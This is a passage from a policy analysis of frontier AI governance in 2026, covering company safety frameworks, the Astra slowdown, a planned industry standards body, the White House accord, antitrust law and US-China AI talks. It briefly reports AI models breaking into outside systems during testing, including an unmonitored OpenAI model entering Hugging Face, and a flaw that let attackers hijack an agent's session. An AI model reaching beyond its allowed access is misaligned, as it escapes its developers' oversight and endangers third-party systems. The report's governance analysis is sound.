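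The index is newer and broader than Wang's study, but it is harder to check because each expert weighs the evidence as they see fit and the individual grades are confidential. The Future of Life Institute also counts whether a company answered its questionnaire (five of the nine did) and whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute organized. The second indicator measures agreement with the institute more than safety, though these are only two of the 37 indicators.

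Neither study can capture much of what happens inside a company. The index ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, but that summer one of OpenAI's unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. OpenAI hadn't been monitoring the model because it had underestimated the model's abilities, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. Outsiders can't always establish even basic facts about staffing. According to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI replied that the team still existed.

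Companies sometimes report their own lapses. After the first year of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), Anthropic (2026) found that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that some of its tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk. It now promises to have an outside party review, roughly once a year, whether it followed its own procedures.

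### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic used to promise that it wouldn't train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards, whatever other developers did. It dropped this promise on 24 February 2026, in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. The current version (2026), which took effect on 8 July, gives a "collective action problem" as the reason. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the careless developers would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It acknowledges that this hasn't happened yet.

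The policy now separates what Anthropic will do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For example, Anthropic will keep its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse and publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by an AI governance research institute, confirms that Anthropic lowered none of its existing safeguards. But some stronger measures it had planned, such as security against the most capable state hackers, are now recommendations to the industry.

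Anthropic's remaining promises to delay apply only to "highly capable" models. These are models that could replace its entire research staff at a competitive cost, or that seem to have doubled the pace of AI progress. What it has to do depends on its rivals:

- If Anthropic is clearly ahead, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only for as long as it believes it has a significant lead.
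- If it has strong evidence that every rival with such a model has contained the risk, it will match or exceed their safeguards, and delay if necessary.
- If a rival adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to do so, but won't necessarily delay.

The list doesn't cover the case where a close rival has weak safeguards. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing then, but doesn't promise to. If it justifies going ahead by comparing its risks with those of other developers, it must publish its reasoning. Its board, and the independent trust that helps choose the board, must also approve the risk report.

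Since April 2025, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has allowed the company to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a dangerously capable system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that the rival has done this and judge that relaxing its safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and stay more protective than the rival. OpenAI reasons that a rival's release could raise the risk to the world so much that its own safeguards would achieve less. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew immediate criticism.

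Google DeepMind took a similar position in February 2025, when it warned that its adoption of the measures in its framework might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. It argued that some safeguards do society little good unless everyone uses them. The Future of Life Institute lists Google DeepMind, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI among the companies that have weakened or dropped pledges to pause.

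The clauses differ when a company doesn't know what its rivals are doing, which will be most of the time. OpenAI must still keep its safeguards, because it may drop them only after confirming that a rival lacks them. Anthropic has no duty to delay, because that duty applies only once it has clear evidence that it is well ahead or that its rivals are careful.

Companies have also changed their promises for reasons unrelated to rivals. In October 2024, after the late tests, Anthropic extended the interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six, arguing that the short interval had led to rushed work. In May 2025, the month it first applied its stricter security standard to a model, it removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers the standard had to stop. It argued that the dangers came mainly from large numbers of users getting round a model's safeguards, not from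 employees stealing the model. Both arguments are reasonable, but a company that changes its promises shortly before or after they become inconvenient will rarely be found to have broken them.

### Broken promises or realistic ones

Critics see the clauses about rivals as a retreat. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers complained that a "moving goalpost" had undermined safety frameworks in general. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded from their report that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a lasting replacement. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider such commitments worthless.

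The critics' best argument is about timing. A promise to hold back is easy to keep while no rival is close, and Anthropic's clause releases the company when a rival catches up, which is when keeping the promise would become hard. The Seoul commitments contain no exception for careless rivals, although they let a company change its approach if it explains why.

In Anthropic's defence, it changed the policy openly and before it had to choose whether to keep its promise. It had also warned in earlier versions that it might revise its commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. Critics reply that the promise read as unconditional, and that Anthropic could have written the condition into it from the start.

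The more interesting defence is that the old promise was never credible. If the race is a stag hunt, keeping the standard after rivals drop it goes against a developer's own interests, so rivals have little reason to believe a promise to keep it whatever they do. A promise to keep it if the others do is believable, and a common minimum requires that kind of promise. On this reading, the clauses show that no company can keep a standard on its own.

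They are weaker evidence for that than they seem, because no company has tried pausing alone and failed. Anthropic changed the policy because it predicted, perhaps correctly, that it would lose its position if it paused alone.

A conditional promise also works only if someone can establish whether its condition has been met. Suppose three companies each promise to hold back once they have strong evidence that the other two are being careful. If none of them can observe the others' internal practices, all three can keep their promises indefinitely without holding back. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which of its scenarios applies. Outside inspection would make these clauses much more useful.

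The argument that one company's restraint achieves little is also stronger for some dangers than for others. If terrorists can get help from a rival's unguarded model, strict safeguards on an equally capable OpenAI model will stop few of them. The argument is weaker for loss of control, because a rival's uncontrolled model doesn't make OpenAI's any safer. Suppose five developers each have a 2% chance per year of causing a disaster by losing control of a model. The chance of at least one disaster is about 9.6%, and it falls to 7.8% if one developer stops. Each developer can truthfully say that it adds less than two percentage points, but if all five go ahead for that reason, the risk stays at 9.6%. OpenAI's condition about overall risk should prevent it from using the clause in such a case, if it assesses the risk honestly.

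### OpenAI's slowdown in August 2026

The promise to hold back was partly tested in 2026. OpenAI's framework has a "Critical" level for the most dangerous capabilities. A model reaches this level for hacking if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. The framework then requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards.

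On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out that its upcoming model Astra had reached this level. It would slow development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and that its largest planned training run was still on hold. The company had also introduced monitoring that adds about 20% to the compute needed for the activity being monitored. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model was at the Critical level.

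This is decent evidence that a voluntary framework can lead a company to give something up, but weaker evidence that OpenAI did what it had promised. Many Astra projects stopped, but some training and testing continued under stricter security. Whether that counts as a halt depends on whether the new controls were good enough for the Critical level, and OpenAI decided that itself. The Hugging Face break-in, which involved a different model, had also given the company a strong reason to slow down, so nobody can tell how much of the delay was due to the framework. OpenAI had written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level, but it announced the rewrite only after Astra might already have reached it.

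### Which promises companies keep

Companies mostly keep promises to publish information, especially information they want customers to have. In Wang's study, all sixteen companies reported what their models could do, and fifteen reported which uses were inappropriate. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had arrangements to share non-public information about their models with the government, and only they had tested for all the risks listed in the commitments. The contrast is partly due to the study's method, because publication is always easier to detect from public documents than anything else. But the Seoul record shows a similar pattern, with twelve frameworks published and only six that contained the whole promise to hold back.

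The record is poor or impossible to assess for promises that are expensive to keep and that outsiders can't observe, most clearly promises about security. Promises to stop developing or deploying AI are even worse, because companies have kept the right to rewrite them and to decide when they apply.

California requires companies to follow their published frameworks, but companies can keep voluntary promises out of the framework that the law covers, and the state may then have no power to enforce those promises. In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), which is designed to meet "baseline legal requirements" and serves as the company's official framework under the California law. OpenAI's rule about halting development remains in the Preparedness Framework, a separate document that includes practices going beyond the law. Anthropic also deals with legal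 requirements separately from its RSP.

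## How developers agree with each other and with Washington

If a developer will hold back only when its rivals do, it needs to know what they are doing. In 2026 the leading American developers let a government office test their models, began planning their own standards body, and signed an accord with the president. All of this was voluntary, and so far little of it lets one developer see what another is doing.

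### Testing before release

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, tests models for dangerous capabilities and security flaws. Its predecessor under President Biden signed testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. In May 2026 CAISI made new agreements with developers on voluntary testing before release.

Government testers can draw on classified knowledge of weapons and hacking that a company's own staff lack. They can also find ordinary flaws. In 2025 OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined them could take control of the agent's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed both within one business day. Any company would welcome a result like that, but it would find it harder to accept a finding that its model is too dangerous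 to release, and CAISI has no power to stop the release.

On 2 June Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and security. According to AGORA's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026), the order sets up a clearinghouse for AI cybersecurity and calls for classified benchmarks to test models. A voluntary framework under the order gives the federal government early access to frontier models for review. The administration cut the review period from 90 days to 30.

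A 30-day review leaves little time for testing and repairs. METR's guide to the EU's Code of Practice recommends giving outside evaluators at least twenty business days, or four weeks, which would leave two days for the testers to write up their findings and for the developer to fix any problems. A 90-day review would have left about two months for repairs and another round of tests. But a developer that volunteers for a 90-day review loses three months to any rival that doesn't, so a shorter review may produce more testing overall if it persuades more developers to take part. In *FLI President on the White House Executive Order* (2026), Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, called the order "an important step in the right direction" but added that "voluntary frameworks are not enough".

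The White House went through its AI framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others in early August, but wouldn't publish it. Smaller developers objected. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) described critics' fear that officials were quietly deciding who would get a head start. The framework also apparently leaves out open-weight models. That would be an odd gap, because testing is especially valuable before the release of a model that nobody can recall afterward. On 9 September, a coalition of advocacy groups asked Trump to release the text (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

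Keeping the test questions secret makes sense because a developer could otherwise train its model to do well on them, but that reason doesn't apply to the rules. Examination boards similarly publish the syllabus but keep the exam questions secret. Unless the rules are public, a developer outside the process can't prepare for it, and nobody outside can tell whether officials treat every company alike.

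### From Hassabis's proposal to the September weekend

On 14 July Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed an American-led standards body for frontier AI. He preferred a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private organization that regulates US stockbrokers, to a new federal agency. Hassabis stepped down about three weeks later, but the proposal was not abandoned.

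Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were already privately discussing an AI safety standards body when Amodei published his first essay on pacing on Saturday 12 September, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. In the essay, he called on AI companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. That weekend, the heads of rival laboratories, including Altman, endorsed slower development. The following Tuesday, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

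These statements were easy to make because none committed a company to a date or a limit. They may still have been useful, because in a stag hunt, a chief executive who tells customers and investors that development should slow down gives rivals a reason to think cooperation is a little more likely.

Meta wasn't part of the plan, and Zuckerberg reportedly advised Trump against the standards body (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). Meta is close enough to the frontier to be a pivotal party in Underdal's sense, so its objection counted for more than a small developer's would have.

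### How the brokers' regulator works

Congress first allowed associations of brokers to regulate their own members in 1938, and FINRA took on its present form in 2007. It is a private, non-profit organization that oversees more than 3,000 firms and is funded largely by their fees. Its examiners inspect the firms' books and sales practices, and it can fine, suspend or expel a firm. In 2021, it fined the trading app Robinhood $57 million, partly for giving customers misleading information.

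FINRA's power comes from the government. Federal law requires nearly every broker that deals with the public to join. FINRA must file its rules with the federal Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which approves most of them after taking public comments. A firm that FINRA punishes can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. In 2024 an appeals court temporarily stopped FINRA from expelling one brokerage before the SEC had reviewed the case, because the court doubted that a private body could make the final decision on whether a firm stays in business.

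Google, OpenAI and Anthropic considered a partnership with the government but turned to self-regulation after those efforts stalled, according to 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026), a report on a Chinese financial news site. Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026) gives the provisional English name of the planned standards body, which shortens to SAFA.

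| | FINRA | SAFA, as planned in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to join | Nearly every broker that deals with the public | Nobody |
| Who approves the rules | The SEC, in most cases | No government body |
| What it can do to a violator | Fine, suspend or expel it | Only what its members agree to accept |
| What expulsion means | The firm can no longer deal with the public | The developer can go on selling its models |

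In late September the companies were aiming to start SAFA by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. They had approached Sriram Krishnan about becoming its chief executive. Krishnan, a former venture capitalist, advised the White House on AI until June. According to 金融界, SAFA would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents, and turn the companies' voluntary promises into specific practices. It would also decide who is qualified to audit models and laboratories.

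Keeping a shared list of qualified auditors could be the most useful of these jobs, because it would make it harder for a company to hire a lenient one. Turning promises into practices would help too. If a company promised to run a particular test by a particular date, rather than to test "as appropriate", outsiders could prove it if the company broke its promise.

The working group hadn't settled whether SAFA should test models itself, as CAISI does now. A private body could probably hire more people and pay them better, but it would struggle to test whether models could help someone build nuclear weapons, since much of the relevant knowledge is classified. It would also depend on money from the companies it tests, and a few large firms would write the rules for everyone else.

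### The White House accord, clause by clause

Two weeks after OpenAI confirmed the standards-body plan, six companies signed the White House accord. The accord, formally titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", is one page long, plus a page of signatures. Trump signed it with Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei, Zuckerberg, Elon Musk of xAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Nvidia mainly sells chips to companies that train large models. Microsoft and Amazon, which also train such models, did not sign.

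webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) goes through the text almost line by line. In the first layer, each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment in "areas like" cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It must also ensure that its models don't hack or access technical systems in unintended ways. This is the strictest clause in the accord, because it requires a result and not just a procedure. At least three of the six companies would have broken it that summer: Mascellino points out that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed incidents in which their models reached outside systems during testing.

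The second layer is an internal team that checks whether the controls are "operating as intended" and has problems fixed. The third is an outside auditor or evaluator who checks the same thing independently. Both compare the controls only with what the company intended, so weak controls can pass. Suppose a company intends to flag a model only if it can design a complete biological weapon unaided, and its monitoring does exactly that. The company passes, no matter how much the model helps with each separate step. The accord supplies no standard that an auditor could use to judge whether the controls are adequate.

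The fourth layer is an independent board committee. It receives reports from everyone else and is supposed to see that problems get fixed, but the accord doesn't give it the power to stop a release. Its influence will vary between companies. At Meta, for example, Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes, so he can replace directors who displease him.

The structure closely resembles the rules for company accounts that Congress tightened in 2002, after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Managers run controls on the figures, an outside firm audits them, and independent directors supervise the audit. But those auditors work from detailed public standards, a federally supervised board inspects the auditors, and a chief executive who knowingly certifies false accounts can go to prison. Shareholders can also read the result. Under the accord, the reports go to the company's own directors.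 The accord promises to give customers and the public confidence in the technology, but it doesn't require anyone to show them anything.

Rivals would also learn little about each other. The accord has each company police itself, although Trump told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other", according to *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026). The closest it comes to mutual oversight is a promise to meet regularly and update safety standards as models improve. It sets no date for the first meeting and doesn't explain how the companies would settle a disagreement. It also contains no capability or computing threshold and no penalty. The deadlines the companies accepted in December cover only the hiring of auditors and the companies' internal standards.

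Trump also announced that he planned to appoint a board of ten people to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The accord's text doesn't mention the board. It also doesn't address disclosure, and a board with access to the auditors' reports could do a lot to make up for that. Without that access, the board would have to monitor the companies from the outside, as the public does.

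The signatories left the White House with different ideas of what they had agreed to. Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, treated the accord as the companies "accepting responsibility", while Amodei called it only "a start". Earlier the same day, Trump had promised that the government wouldn't limit AI development. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) noted in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies were already taking some of the measures or had already promised them. The accord is therefore fairly shallow by Downs and colleagues' test, which compares what parties do with what they would have done anyway. The board committee and the outside auditor are the parts most likely to be new for some signatories.

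Three companies planned a standards body, and six, with Meta among the newcomers, then signed an accord with weaker terms. This also fits Underdal's law of the least ambitious program, in which the least enthusiastic party limits what a group can agree on. Trump's dislike of regulation would explain the weak text equally well, though, so this is only one suggestive case.

### When rivals may agree

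The stag hunt in the worked game ends well if the two developers can assure each other that they will both keep the standard. Conversations of that kind could raise concerns under American competition law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements between businesses that unreasonably restrain trade, and customers harmed by such an agreement can sue for three times their losses.

A court first asks whether there was an agreement. Rivals don't break Section 1 by independently doing the same thing, and in 2007 the Supreme Court held that a lawsuit must allege more than parallel behaviour to suggest a conspiracy. Anthropic's 14-day wait doesn't raise this problem, since the company adopted it alone. Several chief executives writing in favour of slower development is weaker evidence of an agreement than a signed document, but it is still some evidence. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission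 took action against Valassis, a printer of newspaper coupons, because its head had used a call with investors to tell a rival on what terms it would end a price war. The Commission didn't have to show that the rival had accepted. A promise to slow down if others do is the most useful kind in a stag hunt, but it can resemble the offer Valassis made to its rival.

If there is an agreement, a court will judge it by its content. Courts condemn price-fixing, and agreements that do nothing but restrict output, without considering justifications. They weigh the benefits of most other agreements, normally including joint safety standards, against the harm to competition. A standard is easiest to defend if it has a technical basis, if outsiders had a fair chance to influence it, and if it restricts competition no more than safety requires. Makers of steel electrical conduit failed to meet these conditions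 in the 1980s, when they packed a fire-safety association's meeting with 230 new members to keep plastic conduit out of its electrical code. The Supreme Court let a plastics manufacturer's claim against them stand.

A common minimum also has to leave companies free to exceed it. In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million because German carmakers had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust more thoroughly than the law required.

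A joint limit on pace is riskier than a joint test, because better models sooner is much of what AI companies compete to offer. Consider four promises that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic might make to one another:

- Each will test new models for help with biological weapons, using the same method.
- None will release a model that fails the test until it has fixed the problem.
- None will train a model beyond an agreed limit until safety research reaches a milestone.
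- Each will wait 90 days before using any new frontier model for research.

The first hardly restricts competition. The second keeps some products off the market, but only those that fail, and a company that solves the problem first can still release first. The third makes a company that is ready to go further wait until the others agree that the milestone has been reached. OpenAI's proposed limits on capability could belong in this third group, depending on who decides whether the milestone has been reached. The fourth delays every company, whether or not its model is dangerous.

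The developers' natural defence is that racing makes AI unsafe. In the 1970s a professional society of engineers made a similar argument for forbidding its members to bid against each other on price, claiming that cheap engineering would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider that argument in 1978. The Sherman Act rests on the assumption that competition is good, so anyone who thinks competition itself is harmful has to take the argument to Congress. AI developers could reply that their rule targets a specific danger and does not restrict pricing, and that the harm would fall on people who never bought the product. That is a better argument than the engineers had, but no company would want to be the first to try it, because losing could mean paying triple damages.

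Approval from the White House wouldn't protect them either. In 1940 the Supreme Court ruled that oil companies couldn't excuse a price-fixing scheme by showing that officials had known of it and tacitly approved. Stock exchanges, however, could fix their members' commissions until 1975 without breaking the Sherman Act, because a federal statute gave the SEC the power to review the rates. SAFA's planners lost their best claim to the same protection when they gave up on government oversight.

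### The waiver and the lawsuit

Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver that would let companies hold safety talks. Altman replied that safety work need not wait for one. The Associated Press reported both positions in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Altman is probably right about shared tests, incident reports and security advice, since industries routinely exchange these, but the waiver matters more for an agreement on the pace of AI development.

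The Justice Department can write a letter stating that it doesn't currently intend to challenge a proposed agreement on antitrust grounds. This is fairly quick, but it doesn't stop customers or state governments from suing. Only Congress can do that, and it has done so for national defence. The Defense Production Act gives companies a defence against antitrust claims if they join a voluntary agreement for national defence under government supervision. The Attorney General first has to find that no less anticompetitive agreement would achieve the same purpose. The government used this provision in 2020 so that medical suppliers could coordinate during the pandemic. It is uncertain whether an agreement to slow AI would qualify, especially under a president who wants to speed it up.

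On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (the merged company that includes xAI), alleging that the leaders' public support for slowing development amounted to an illegal agreement. The subscribers will have to show that there was an agreement and that they lost something by it. The loss will be hard to show because the companies kept releasing models. But even a weak case can discourage cooperation. Company lawyers will advise executives to say less to each other, and the cautious executives who follow that advice may be the ones most inclined to cooperate.

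In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, published antitrust experts' answers on the subject in *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. A sensible argument for that view is that a "safety" exemption would be hard to limit, since almost any delay to a rival's product can be presented as a safety measure. Guidance could instead list permitted activities, such as sharing test methods, but it would do little to protect a joint waiting period. If developers want one, the safest route is a law that imposes it on all of them, because companies that obey a statute aren't conspiring with each other. They may also lobby for such a law together, since the courts protect joint petitions to the government.

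### Bills in Congress

By early December 2026 Congress had passed no general law on the safety of frontier models. Much of the debate has been over whether a federal law should override state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025 Trump signed an order meant to protect companies from varying state laws, which the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) calls an "inconsistent and costly compliance regime." An executive order can direct officials to challenge those laws in court, but it can't repeal them.

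The administration has therefore also asked Congress to act. AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026) describes a legislative proposal that would override state AI laws and create no new regulator. The proposal hadn't become law when AGORA collected the text on 1 July.

Other proposals would add duties. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill requiring developers to put their most advanced models through a testing programme at the Department of Energy before release. Violators would pay at least $1 million a day. Like any other bill, it will have to be reintroduced if it hasn't passed by 3 January 2027, when the current Congress ends. OpenAI has published its own blueprint, which includes evaluations for severe risks, comparable transparency reports, outside audits and a condition for selling to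 the government. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that the blueprint reads like a list of obligations but is "a sequence with unstated prerequisites". An audit, for example, can't begin until somebody has decided what the auditor should check. The same objection applies to the accord, which had companies hiring auditors before they had agreed on a common standard.

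Companies reasonably object to fifty sets of rules. A developer releases the same model nationwide, so it has to follow the strictest state on each point, and voters in the other states have no say in that. Conflicting deadlines and definitions also take staff away from safety work. Supporters of state laws answer that Congress has had years to write something better, and that the states are the only American governments that have put binding safety duties on frontier developers.

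The effect of an override depends on what replaces the state laws. Amodei's proposed federal law would leave stricter state rules in place. A law that overrode them but included his testing requirements would still raise the minimum in most respects. An override with no new duties would lower it. Developers would no longer have to report serious incidents to New York within 72 hours or send California summaries of the risks from internal use, and Illinois's annual audits would never begin. The accord would remain, but it does not require signatories to report incidents to the government.

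## What the United States, China and other states have agreed

American laws and accords don't bind developers in China, and American executives often cite Chinese competition as a reason not to slow down much. A common minimum standard for frontier AI will therefore eventually need the support of both governments. None of their agreements so far restricts what a developer may train or release.

| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
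|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons | The same |
| Washington, September 2026 | A dialogue, with the next exchange "by" November, and a channel for incidents | The same, but "in" November |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | No major military operation without a human involved | AI should stay under human control; nothing on military decisions |

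### Nuclear weapons

Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published this in nearly the same words, along with a promise to develop military AI prudently. They probably gave up little by agreeing. The United States, Britain and France had already made a similar commitment on nuclear weapons in 2022, and Congress wrote the principle of human control into the annual defence act a month after Lima.

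The promise covers the decision but not the information used to make it. A missile fired from another continent takes about half an hour to arrive, so a president might have ten minutes to respond. If an AI system reports an attack, estimates the damage and recommends a reply, a president who simply agrees has still made the decision. A stricter rule could require people to confirm the attack with sensors that don't depend on the AI. The Lima statement has no such rule and no way to check whether the promise is kept.

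### The Washington summit

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to hold government talks on AI. Officials met that September, shortly before Xi's visit to Washington. US and Chinese officials had met about AI once before, in Geneva in May 2024, under Biden. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), China's commerce ministry called the September meeting the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultations. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, who negotiate about tariffs, were therefore negotiating about AI too. That makes it easier to trade a safety promise for a commercial one, but a dispute over tariffs could delay the safety talks.

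Each government published its own list of results after the summit. China's list, *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026), includes a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" and a communication channel for AI incidents. It also mentions a planned memorandum between the two armed forces on crisis communication. The White House's passage on AI, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026), is almost identical but uses Trump's term "super intelligence".

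The White House announced that both sides had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), but China's text uses "AI" throughout. The difference is harmless while the two sides have only promised to talk, but it could matter if a later agreement attached duties to "super intelligence". Most people use that term for systems far beyond human ability, so a government could argue that the duties didn't apply to any existing model.

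China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, described a broader understanding. The New Indian Express' *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026) quotes him as saying that the leaders agreed to jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI. Neither government's published passage on AI contains that promise.

### The channel for AI incidents

Neither text defines an incident. Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to disclose. In November, Bessent told an American audience that the two governments were building direct channels to warn each other promptly of serious incidents, according to Sputnik's *美财政部长：美国和中国启动新一轮人工智能对话* (2026). They also planned to exchange good practices for testing advanced models (EconoTimes, *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents*, 2026). As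 of 17 November, officials still hadn't explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

The hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 also began without any duty to use it. They added that duty in 1971, when each promised to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorized or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and create a risk of war. The AI channel does not yet have an equivalent duty to notify.

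A warning channel between governments also depends on fast reporting at home, because a government can't pass on a warning it hasn't received. Suppose an American company's AI agents break into a Chinese bank by mistake. State laws may not require the company to report a break-in that injures nobody, and the White House accord requires no incident reports, so the American official responsible for the channel might first hear about the attack from Chinese officials.

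Even then, it would work better for accidents than for cheating, since a government secretly breaking an agreement won't report itself. Governments may also not answer the phone. American officials had trouble getting their Chinese counterparts to take a call after a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane in 2001, and after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in 2023.

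### The November dialogue

It is unclear whether the dialogue planned for November took place. On 24 November, a photo caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described it as scheduled for that month. No announcement of a meeting or any result had appeared by early December. Trump and Xi talked about AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. That might count as an "exchange", but it wasn't the detailed discussion Chinese negotiators had described.

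玉渊谭天, in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, gives the fullest account of what they wanted to discuss. The account, known in English as Yuyuan Tantian, has links to China's state broadcaster, CCTV. A person involved in the negotiations on the Chinese side told it that time had been very short in September, so the two sides would take up specific problems in November. It named three subjects:

- shared categories and grades of risk, including what counts as a serious loss of control
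- which incidents each side must report, how soon and in what detail, and what happens if it doesn't
- a full part for China, and a bigger one for other countries, in discussions about AI

The second subject would make using the channel a requirement, because it includes consequences for staying silent. In the Caixin article, Gilad Abiri proposed that the talks also cover what developers must do before they release a system. The talks would then address the content of a minimum standard for the first time.

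### Human involvement in military decisions

The day after the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes two versions of the rule, one covering "any military decisions" and the other only "major" actions. An AI system that chose a single drone's target without human involvement would break the first version, but perhaps not the second.

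In the account from China's state news agency Xinhua, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), Xi calls on the two countries to guard against AI's security risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The account doesn't mention military decisions. Xi may have agreed to more than Xinhua reported, but there is no joint text, so the only evidence for a military rule is one American official's description.

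The word "involved" can also be read in many ways. In a 2022 paper for United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, China described unacceptable weapons as having several features together, including that nobody could stop them once they had started. A Pentagon directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, a standard that allows some weapons to select targets themselves. Both armed forces could probably continue their current plans and still claim to have a human involved.

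### What each side wants

Chinese leaders usually describe AI safety as a matter of control. Xi did so in July 2026 when he opened the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China launched with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (Center for American Progress, 2026), from a left-leaning Washington think tank, quotes him as saying that AI must be "secure and controllable". He also promoted openness, which commentators took to mean the open-weight models that Chinese companies give away.

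Since 2023, companies in China have had to complete a security assessment and register with regulators before offering many generative AI services to the public. Much of the assessment concerns political content. A voluntary national framework, which a standards committee revised in September 2025, also covers loss of control over AI and help with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. China therefore has more practice than the United States in making developers get approval before a release, though mostly to prevent harms other than these.

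The Center for American Progress suggests that Beijing has a self-interested reason to cooperate. The Communist Party wants above all to stay in power, and a rogue AI that caused chaos across China could threaten its rule. Party leaders may think that they have their own laboratories under control and that the main danger is an American company rushing out a model. This account of their motives is an outsider's guess.

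In a post in early September, CCTV set two conditions for talks. The governments first had to distinguish a "genuine security threat" from technological competition, and the United States had to show that any rules would bind its own companies, for example by investigating Anthropic and submitting it to outside audits. After the May summit, Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai called the long-term prospects for cooperation promising.

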